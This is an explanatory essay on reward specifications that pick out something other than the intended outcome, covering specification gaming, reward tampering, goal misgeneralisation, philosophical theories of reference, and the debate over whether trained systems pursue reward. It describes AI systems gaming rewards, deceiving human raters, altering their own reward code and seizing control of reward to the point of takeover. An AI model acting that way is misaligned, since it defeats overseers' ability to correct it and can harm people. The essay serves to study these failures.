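# Reward specifications that describe an intended outcome but pick out something else

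## What does it mean for a reward to describe one thing and pick out another?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. A program or a person assigns a number, called the reward, to the machine's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that highly scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers choose the reward to track an outcome they want, but a machine can learn to earn the reward without bringing that outcome about. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report having collected about 60 examples of this.

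In one of the simplest examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's underside, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The underside is high when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Turning a block over is much easier than grasping, lifting and aligning it, so the arm flipped the red block instead of stacking it.

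In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found that the arm learned nothing when they rewarded only a finished stack, because random movement almost never produces one. They therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While they were still designing these rewards, one version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected it by flipping the brick. In another failure, the arm did not stack at all, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000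 trials, so the flip was only a bug in development, but it is a useful example here because the mistake is easy to see.

A little vocabulary makes the case easier to take apart. The *policy* is the function that turns what the arm observes into what it does next. Popov and colleagues write it u_t = π(x_t; θ): at time t the policy π takes in the state x_t (joint angles, positions of the bricks) and returns velocities u_t for the joints, while θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The *reward* r_t is a number that the simulation computes from the state and the action. The *optimiser* is the algorithm that changes θ so as to raise

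J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) r_t ],

the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Training* is the whole loop of acting, scoring and adjusting, which here ran for millions of steps. Stacking enters the formula only through r. The reward was not among the arm's observations either; it acted on the policy from outside, by way of the changes that the optimiser made to θ.

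### Four things that can come apart

Several links connect the designers' wish to the arm's behaviour. The *intended outcome* is the state of the world the designers want, here a red block resting on a blue one. The *reward specification* is the rule they write down, here a rule about the height of a face. The *reward process* is the physical chain that delivers the number. In a simulator, this is code that reads coordinates; in a language model's training, it is perhaps a rater, a screen and a database. The *target* is what the trained system steers towards, as shown by what it pursues when circumstances change.

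Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, have a shorter version of this chain. Their example is a robot that must carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, which tells the robot to keep some distance from objects and deducts points for slowness, and the "revealed specification" is how the robot behaves once in use. The scheme is serviceable, but observed behaviour mixes what a system pursues with how well it pursues it. A robot that drops the mug through clumsiness has a different fault from one whose goal never included where the mug ended up. The scheme also has no separate category for the machinery that computes the reward, which a capable system might reach.

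Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Besides the flipped block, their examples include a boat in a racing game that circled a marina hitting the same green blocks for points and never finished the race. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying fault "goal misspecification", meaning that the objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. A fuller rule for the red block would add that its top face must be above its bottom face and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions. Unexpected solutions can also be good ones. Krakovna and colleagues place the flip on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished human Go experts when the program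 AlphaGo played it, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

Reward tampering occurs when a system interferes with the reward process, causing it to depart from the written rule. Any specification exists in some physical form, such as code on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to change it. In the extreme case, an AI takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value. The flipped block was not tampering, since the simulator correctly measured what the faulty rule specified. A simulated hand that hovered between a camera and a ball, so that a human evaluator thought it had grasped the ball, is harder to classify. It left the rater and the code alone but gave the rater misleading information. It counts as tampering if the term covers interference with the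 rater's information, but Krakovna and colleagues treat it as gaming that arises from mistaken human feedback.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when the reward was right throughout training but the system still acquired a different target. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an agent trained on video-game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end ran past the coin when the experimenters moved it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. An agent that blunders about has failed in capability, which is usually less harmful because it does nothing effectively. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire"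 it, and neither do the words "pursue" and "target" as used here.

These failures overlap, and researchers classify them differently. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as part of specification gaming. They also count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task, which makes a coin that never moves a specification fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes gaming to flawed specifications and misgeneralisation to underspecified ones, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead describes under-specification as a frequent cause of *misspecification*, attributes misgeneralisation to limited data, and says tampering can count as a kind of misgeneralisation. The failures can also occur together. The Google DeepMind paper cites models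 that had opportunities for minor gaming in training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to alter the code of their own reward function. Identifying the link at which a system went wrong is usually more informative than arguing over the label.

### Wanting a sloop

The flip was possible because the description fitted more things than its writers intended. Philosophers of language have long studied how descriptions relate to what people want and mean, and their tools apply to this problem.

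W. V. Quine, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), considered the sentence "I want a sloop", a sloop being a small sailing boat. It has two readings, which he set out in logical notation, where ∃x means "there is some x such that":

∃x (x is a sloop and I wish that I have x)

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop and I have x)

On the upper reading, which Quine called relational, the speaker wants a particular sloop, perhaps one moored in the harbour. On the lower reading, which he called notional, the speaker wants "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop will do. A different but equally good sloop would satisfy only the second speaker. Philosophers now more often call these readings *de re* ("of the thing") and *de dicto* ("of what is said"). In another of Quine's examples, Witold may wish that a particular candidate were president, or may simply wish that his country had a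 president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* explains that verbs like "want" and "hunt" allow both readings. "Buy" does not, because anyone who buys a sloop buys a particular one.

Philosophers dispute how to analyse the difference. Quine himself distrusted his upper formula. He imagined a man called Ralph who suspects a stranger in a brown hat of spying and considers a man he once saw at the beach a pillar of the community, without realising that they are the same person. Whether Ralph believes *of that person* that he is a spy seems to depend on how one describes the person, and the formula cannot represent this. Michael Nelson (2019) separates three conceptions of the contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*. One concerns grammar, and another concerns whether a property belongs directly to an object.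 The third concerns substitution, and counts a report of someone's attitude as de re if it stays true when one swaps in another name for the same thing. Philosophers disagree about how the three are related.

The only part of this dispute that applies to robot arms is the question of what would satisfy a want when the thing wanted does not fit its description. Even this applies only loosely. A boat is an individual object, whereas each attempt at a flip produces a new flip, and the "particular thing" that a trained system pursues will nearly always be a kind of result.

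Quine's distinction applies to a person who wants something, but Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) draws one that is more useful for a person giving an instruction. Someone who finds Smith horribly murdered may say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it. Donnellan calls this the attributive use of the description. Someone who sees Jones behaving oddly on trial for the murder may say the same words and mean Jones. In this referential use, the speaker still refers to Jones even if he is innocent, because the description only serves to draw attention to him.

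Donnellan extends the point to orders, which are closer to rewards. A speaker who says "Bring me the book on the table" may have a certain book in mind. If that book is beside the table, a sensible helper fetches it anyway and asks whether it is the one the speaker meant. But suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should go. Then only a book on that table will do, and if there is none, nobody can carry out the order. The words are the same in both cases. Donnellan says of what the speaker has in mind, "The sentence by itself does not tell us any of this."

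Designers who write a reward are often like the person who wants a certain book. They want stacking, and they use the height of a face to specify it. The optimiser is given only that description, so it raises J through whatever fits the rule, as though the designers had used the description attributively. Sometimes designers do use it that way. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent scores by exploiting a loophole, because a high score is both what they asked for and what they wanted. If the designers of the stacking task had likewise wanted only the height they rewarded, the flip would count as a success.

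The analogy has a limit. In Donnellan's examples, the description typically fails because nothing fits it or because the person the speaker has in mind does not. The rule about the underside fit a proper stack, but it also fit an upside-down block. The designers wrongly assumed that only a proper stack could satisfy it. Their remark that a brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it makes a similar mistake.

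### What each system would do with the block

A trained system may pursue whatever fits the written description behind its reward, whatever the designers meant by that description, or some particular thing that happened to fit it in training. In the last case, the system would keep pursuing that thing even where it no longer fits the description. A thought experiment with the arm shows how these targets differ.

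Suppose the rule gives more reward for more height, and after training someone puts a tall shelf within the arm's reach. On another day there is no shelf, but the designers now want the red block on a green block.

| What the system pursues | Setup as in training | Shelf within reach | Designers now want red on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever fits the written rule (a high underside) | Flips, as the easiest way | Puts the red block on the shelf | Flips |
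| Whatever the designers mean | Stacks red on blue | Stacks red on blue | Stacks red on green, once it learns of the change |
| A particular result from training: the flip | Flips | Flips | Flips |
| A particular result from training: red on blue | Stacks red on blue | Stacks red on blue | Stacks red on blue |

The shelf distinguishes the system that follows the written rule from the habitual flipper, since the two behaved alike until then. It does not distinguish a system that pursues whatever the designers intend from one that only aims to put red blocks on blue ones. Both behave perfectly until the designers want something different, when only the first changes its goal to match. That system wants what the designers want de dicto, which is what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano means by an AI trying to do what its operator wants. It could still flip the block if it wrongly concluded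 that the designers wanted this.

Training covers only the first of the three setups. In that setup, if the two blocks are the same size, flipping the red block raises its underside to about the same height as stacking it does. A rule based only on that height therefore gives all four systems about the same reward for a finished attempt.

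## Why can the rewards a system receives not settle what they were meant to reward?

A designer who suspects that an arm has learned to flip blocks can put a shelf in the training room and score what the arm does there. Varying the training this way rules out many wrong targets, but it cannot rule out all of them, because every example reaches the learner through the reward process and some of the wrong targets are parts of that process.

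### From the farm to the button

A simple case appears in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment. Designers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and two people teach it what counts. User1 places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries. User2 watches and presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry there, and each press labels the scene as a positive example. After training, the AI can put objects of its own on the pedestal. The label on a training scene thus comes at the end of a chain of causes:

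strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it over → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The designers mean to reward putting a strawberry on the pedestal, but the AI receives only User2's button press. Several concepts classify the training scenes in the same way: things that come from strawberry farms, strawberries, things that User2 takes for strawberries, and events that end with the button being pressed. These concepts no longer match once the AI makes its own objects. A realistic plastic strawberry fools User2, who presses the button. A small robot that sprouts legs, runs over and presses the button itself gets the same reward without fooling anyone. Both earn a positive label, so the labels don't identify either as a mistake.

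Suppose User1 shows 1,000 scenes and User2 makes no errors. All four concepts then predict all 1,000 labels. Now suppose, as Arbital does, that User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. "Strawberry" mispredicts that label, and so does "what User2 takes for a strawberry", because User2 never mistook the scarf for a strawberry. Only "the button went down" still predicts all 1,000. If a wax strawberry had fooled User2 instead, "what User2 takes for a strawberry" would also have predicted the label, but "strawberry" would still have mispredicted it.

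Errors of this sort always favour the later link. A strawberry can affect the label only through User2's eyes, judgement and hand, so a concept about the hand already takes the strawberry into account, whereas a concept about strawberries cannot take account of a banana peel. Information theory has a general result to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Write I(X; L) for the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about the label L. If each link depends only on the one before it, then

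I(strawberry; L) ≤ I(User2's judgement; L) ≤ I(button press; L),

and the three are equal if the later links introduce no errors.

This advantage helps only a learner that can model the later links. An AI that knows nothing of control rooms cannot predict when User2 will slip, so it does best to treat the scarf as noise. Arbital therefore makes the claim about an AI that understands people and buttons well enough. "Strawberry" may be the best concept available while the designers are testing the system, and the problem may appear only later, when the system has learned how User2 thinks. Adding a third person to overrule User2's mistakes only lengthens the chain, since the AI can model and manipulate that person as well.

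### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that even perfect labels from User2 would leave the problem in place. They analyse an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". Cohen explains the argument at length in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

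In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because nobody has misspecified anything here, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful thought about the specification would have avoided the trouble.

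The agent now has at least two hypotheses that fit all its past experience. On the distal hypothesis, its reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, its reward equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it.) The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The figures below are invented.

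| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal hypothesis predicts | Proximal hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper reading 1 in front of the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Same paper, and the world gets worse | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The experiment can refute only the distal hypothesis. To refute the proximal one, the agent would have to see its reward follow the box while the camera showed something else, but the box's number reaches the computer only through the camera. The designers could add another path, such as a cable from the box to the computer. The camera hypothesis would then be false, but the hypothesis that reward equals whatever number arrives at the computer would replace it, and tampering with the cable would confirm it. Arbital describes the same result for strawberries. If the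 AI presses the button to test whether the label tracks User2's opinion or the button, it learns that the label tracks the button.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview, and is clear that some of them can fail.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what each game rewards.
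2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay for useful information. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. The agent does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap for the agent, relative to the rewards at stake.
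5. The agent has a rich enough choice of actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward. Cohen thinks that such a plan would amount to taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. The opponents here are people, who would rather spend the world's energy on things like growing food than on a fortress around a camera.

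Given the first four assumptions, the agent tries something like the paper, sees the result and then acts on the proximal hypothesis. The last two assumptions make that dangerous, but they are also the most speculative. The conclusion about takeover depends on them, while the conclusion about what the agent comes to believe does not. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would tamper, since people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose the reward it could have collected over a long future. That reasoning applies to agents that plan far ahead, but not to a system that optimizes only its score on the current task, which loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards.

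Whether the agent experiments also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the test means giving up one unit of reward and, if the proximal hypothesis is true, knowing this lets the agent gain an extra 0.1 at every later step. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01 expects to gain 0.001 per step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 1,000 steps remain. At a probability of one in a billion, more than ten billion steps would have to remain. In Cohen's own example, an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards should not give up one of them to find out which is true.

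### How fast the odds move

The agent may not need to run an experiment, because accidents such as User2's fall can provide the same evidence. In another example with invented numbers, the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the distal hypothesis, that the label depends on the strawberry, against the proximal hypothesis, that it depends on the button. An ordinary scene has both a strawberry and a button press, or neither. The two hypotheses then give the label the same probability, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1 even after a million such scenes.

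Then User2 slips, and a scarf receives a positive label. On the distal hypothesis this is a fluke, to which the agent gives a probability of 0.01. On the proximal hypothesis it is what one would expect when a hand lands on the button. The agent gives it 0.9, to allow for a faulty contact. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

99 × (0.01 / 0.9) = 1.1

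One slip has brought the odds from 99 to 1 down to about 1.1 to 1. A second slip of the same kind divides them by 90 again, to about 1 to 82, now in favour of the button. Even if the odds had started at a million to one, the fourth slip would have turned them in favour of the button.

The probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 apply only when the agent can tell that User2 pressed the button with no strawberry present. An agent that cannot see User2's hand has no reason to expect a positive label for a scarf under either hypothesis, so the label would hardly change its odds. The calculation also assumes that, under the distal hypothesis, wrong labels are pure chance. A cleverer agent could hold that the label is *supposed* to indicate strawberries but is wrong when User2 falls over. This hypothesis predicts the scarf's label as well as the button hypothesis does, so no number of such slips counts against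 it.

The paper in front of the camera has the same limitation. It refutes a claim about which physical quantity sets the reward, but it does not show what the designers wanted. Someone who finds a thermometer in a cup of tea does not conclude that the room is at 70 degrees, because they already know what the thermometer is for. An agent that already took its reward to be a report about the world could likewise treat the paper as something that spoiled the reading. But it could not have learned from the rewards that they were meant as a report, because they fit equally well with the designers wanting the world to be good and with the designers wanting a high number sent. Cohen and colleagues write of the conclusion that the designers wanted a high number sent that "no observation can refute that". Donnellan's helper has a similar difficulty with "Bring me the book on the table", because the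 words fit both things the speaker might have in mind, and hearing them again does not help.

If the rewards don't distinguish between the two explanations, the agent must rely on something else to choose between them, such as a preference for one kind of explanation or knowledge from elsewhere about what people mean. Language models have a great deal of this knowledge, so they are much more likely to know what their designers meant, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on it.

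### Ways out

Simplicity is the most promising of these tie-breakers, and Cohen grants that it sometimes works. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on a planet called Earth simulates a chess game and issues reward when it evaluates the game as won. The program would also have trouble testing the longer hypothesis, since it can only move pieces. It would assume the distal hypothesis, that winning is what gets rewarded, and would be right to do so.

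The advantage shrinks as the agent's tasks get broader. An agent that runs errands in the real world must model cameras and computers anyway, so adding "my reward is what that camera sees" makes its model only slightly more complex. One common way to formalise a preference for simplicity halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Under that rule, a 20-bit handicap gives the proximal hypothesis prior odds of roughly one to a million. Each slip in the example above offsets about six and a half bits of that handicap. Simplicity could even favour the proximal reading, because "the number the camera sees" is a short description, while strawberries, or a person's satisfaction, may take many more bits to specify.

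One of Cohen's interviewers asks whether designers could perform the experiment themselves, by holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that they would have to tell it through something physical, such as a button that cancels the reward. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "my reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the cancel button", which again fits everything the agent has observed. The designers have gained only a more complicated proximal hypothesis, while the distal hypothesis is unchanged. Cohen thinks that enough such changes might create a large bias against the proximal hypothesis, and would like people to find out. Arbital describes a possible problem with a related plan, which is to forbid the learner any concept that refers to User2 or the button. The learner might then define "strawberry"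 by properties of the object so intricate that they amount to a model of how User2 reacts to it.

A more basic objection is that many trained systems do nothing like forming hypotheses about reward. The robot arm never observed its reward, so it had nothing to investigate. Supervised learners, which only match outputs to labelled examples, are in a similar position. According to *Machine learning, functions and goals*, reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, while supervised learning does not. Only a system that exploits such effects could discover that holding up paper leads to reward.

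Many systems also stop receiving reward when training ends. The agent that ran past the coin in the video game could not have learned from its mistake if nobody was still scoring it. Cohen expects agents that receive no reward after training to be of limited value for some work, because they cannot learn what a new task requires while doing it. The argument depends on this forecast about which systems people will build. The mathematics of the magic box cannot show what training on reward actually produces, which is an empirical question.

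### Flies, specks and retinas

Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from a debate in the philosophy of mind. A signal in a frog's brain makes it dart out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. Philosophers ask whether that signal means that there is a fly, food, a small, dark, moving thing, or merely a certain pattern on the retina.

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, points out that this combines two separate problems. The first, which philosophers call the problem of distal content, is which link in the causal chain the signal represents, the thing outside or its image on the retina. The second assumes that the signal represents the thing outside, and is about whether it represents that thing as a fly, a meal or a moving speck. Designers face both problems. Whether the reward is for the strawberry or the button is a question about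 links, and whether it is for a strawberry or a red cone-shaped object is a question about properties. If User2 cuts the fruit open before pressing the button, plastic strawberries will fail, so better inspection helps with the question about properties, but the question about links remains because the button is still at the end of the chain.

The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the problem of links with ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) recounts, these bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where safety lies, but one could also say that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field and that only the field was misleading. Evolution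 favoured magnets that indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field, so it seems to have selected for indicating both.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects rather than light waves or retinal images. Correlation alone does not seem enough to explain why. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories which rely only on information assign content to the wrong link in the causal chain. Teleological theories add biological function, which is roughly what evolution or learning selected a mechanism for.

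Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's signal means food, because tongue-flicking does its job only when there is food to catch. Karen Neander holds that the signal represents small, dark, moving things, because evolution favoured responding to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to those things. Dretske's own answer was that the creature must have several ways of detecting the same object and be able to learn new ones. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn to detect them by smell. No fixed list of sights, sounds and smells covers everything that might come to trigger the rat's signal, so the snake is the only stable thing for it to be about.

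Schulte appeals instead to constancy mechanisms, such as the one that makes an approaching tennis ball seem to stay the same size while its image on the retina grows. Garson considers this a special case of Dretske's answer, which he prefers. The philosopher Lance Balthazar argues from the chemistry of colour vision that it fails.

If one of these answers carried over to trained systems, a designer could use it to say which link a system's goal is about. Millikan's and Neander's carry over badly. They rely on the fact that a frog that snapped at patterns with no food behind them would have starved, whereas in training, a button press with no strawberry behind it earns exactly as much reward as a press with one. The optimiser keeps whatever raises the reward, so it selects for strawberries as a means to presses, and Neander's asymmetry supports the view that the goal is about the button rather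 than the strawberry.

Dretske's answer seems more useful, though it does not fully solve the problem. Designers could deliver reward by many routes, with different people, cameras and tests, so that the strawberry was the only simple thing in the outside world that all the routes had in common. This would make the raters harder to fool, but the routes would still have to meet somewhere, because the learning algorithm needs a single number. In the kangaroo rat, the routes meet in the signal whose meaning is in question, whereas in a reward process they meet in a piece of hardware that a capable agent might reach. "Whatever number arrives there" is then also a simple description of what all the routes have in common.

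Desires resemble a system's target more closely than perceptions do. On David Papineau's theory, the content of a desire is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. The obvious difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a desire for food leads to bodily movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and finally to greater fitness, and any of these could count as its purpose. Papineau has proposed a rule for choosing among them, but whether the rule always yields one answer is controversial.

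Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that reinforcement learning responds only to how strongly features of the environment correlate with reward. If a bird's inner signal correlates to differing degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and each of these correlates with reward, reinforcement learning does not settle which of them the signal represents. Buckner proposes that a representation is about whatever the creature tends to track better over time as it corrects its own errors. On this view, someone who mistakes wax fruit for an apple, and corrects the mistake on biting it, was already thinking of apples before the bite.

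Whether a system represents what its designers intended then depends on which errors it corrects. If it revises its beliefs when a supposed strawberry turns out to be plastic, it is learning to track strawberries. If it revises them only when the reward differs from what it predicted, it is learning to track the reward process, and Buckner's theory would assign it the content that the designers hoped to exclude.

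*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021), in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, opposes radical enactivists, who want cognitive science to do without representations. It argues that one can interpret reinforcement-learning models of movement in representational terms. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) develop such an interpretation in detail in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. On their account, the predictive models inside a reinforcement-learning system represent states of the algorithm's own "synthetic" environment rather than real hands and leaves, and reward, not accuracy, is the measure of their success. Rusanen and colleagues also note that the standard formalism does not let the agent alter its reward signal directly, since it could then maximise reward trivially. The magic-box argument applies when that stipulation no longer holds, as with a real camera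 and a real sheet of paper.

A theory of content may also be the wrong tool because most teleological theories make content depend on history, while a designer mainly needs to know what a system will do. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman" who comes into existence by accident as an exact physical copy of a living person. On these theories, Swampman's brain states have no content, although nobody could tell him from the original. Similarly, two neural networks with the same weights but different training histories could differ in content and still do the same thing in every situation.

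Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates how a creature's behaviour can differ from what its history selected for. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Philosophers still disagree about what the brain state represents. But if a designer had bred the kimu to avoid snorf, the flag would be a separating case, showing that their target was red.

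## Does training on reward produce a system that wants the outcome, the reward or something else?

Training on reward could shape what machines want as indirectly as predators shaped the kimu, which came to want red. Researchers disagree about what the machines would then pursue. One view is that a sufficiently capable learner aims at reward itself, because no other target fits its training so well. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, replies that reward only strengthens the behaviour that earned it, much as a breeder's choices do, and that the trained system need not want reward. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, expects a learner to want whatever it was thinking about around the time reward arrived, which could be the intended outcome, the reward or something else. Part of the disagreement arises because the three views concern different learning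 algorithms.

### Planning for reward

One can picture Cohen's agent as keeping a list of hypotheses h about where its reward comes from, each with a probability P(h). To choose between plans, it computes

value of a plan = Σ P(h) × (total reward that h predicts for the plan),

summing over the hypotheses, and carries out the plan with the highest value. Suppose honest work would earn 0.6 whether reward depends on the state of the world or on what a camera sees, while fooling the camera would earn 1 if the camera is what counts and nothing otherwise. The agent fools the camera once it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.6, and an experiment like the one with the magic box could take it there. Such an agent has reward as its target by construction. Learning changes only its beliefs about how to get it.

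The purest case is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, which no real computer could do. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then "wirehead", meaning take over its own reward signal. But he knows of no real system trained by reinforcement learning that becomes more like AIXI as it improves, and he considers AIXI irrelevant in practice.

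Most trained systems contain no such planner, so the argument that they aim at reward has to rest on selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the general form of this argument. A pattern of thought's eventual influence depends on how much reward it brings and how likely it was to arise in the first place, much as a Bayesian's final belief depends on the evidence and the prior. The paper's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates its work.

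Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 coding tasks, and in 20 of them a faulty test rejects correct code. An agent that always writes what the user wanted passes 980, while one that works out what each test checks and writes code to satisfy it can pass all 1,000. If both patterns of thought occur during training, the reward reinforces the second more strongly on the 20 tasks with faulty tests and both equally on the rest.

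Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a single, simple goal that applies in every context may gain strength in more circumstances than a goal that applies in only a few. Reward-seeking is one of a family of such goals, all concerned with whatever makes a pattern of thought survive training. A system could also seek reward as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that this extra step of reasoning might fade if training never used it, leaving a system that seeks reward for its own sake.

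### Reward as a multiplier

Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose to get the reward that normally comes with eating pizza, without the pizza, rather than a pizza that brought no reward. The definition concerns choices, so a system could meet it without an explicit representation of reward. Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce systems that primarily value reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not require it to build a model of the world. They include PPO, the algorithm that trained the agent in the coin game.

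The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each action by the rule

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a | x; θ).

Here a is the action the system took in state x, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable in that state. The reward appears only as a multiplier, which determines how far the weights move and reverses the movement if it is negative.

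Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Suppose the robot picks up a piece of rubbish it sees with probability 0.2, and a single weight sets the log-odds of doing so. If it picks up the rubbish and the person gives a reward of 1, then with α set to 1 the update raises the probability to about 0.36. If it drives past and receives nothing, the probability stays the same. If the robot never presses the button itself, that action is never rewarded, so training does nothing to encourage it.

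Later, the robot may learn that the button produces these updates. Turner argues that this gives it no motive to press the button. By then, its weights favour plans that end with rubbish in the bin, and it can foresee that pressing would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is, so pressing is a bad plan by its present aims. However, as Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out in a footnote, the robot might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its aims.

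Turner's summary of the mechanism is that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He first described it in the essay as reward reinforcing the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The gradient points towards any change in the weights that would make the action more probable, even if those weights contributed little to it. Reward still makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation.

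Some theorems in reinforcement learning textbooks seem to contradict Turner, since they guarantee that a learner will converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes each value back to the neighbouring states. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring enormous reward, the value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that the theorems assume a kind of exploration that no real agent carries out, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

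He also gives two replies to the argument from selection. First, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly do not try to maximise their number of descendants, so selecting for something does not in general produce a system that aims at it. Second, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and red-seekers alike.

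The second reply depends on the word "always". In the example of the 1,000 coding tasks, reward did not match correct code in 20, and in those tasks the selection was not equally strong. Turner's argument is therefore safest when the reward process makes no mistakes that the learner could exploit, or when the learner never finds them. The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness, because it shows that selection can fail to produce a matching aim but gives little evidence of how often it will.

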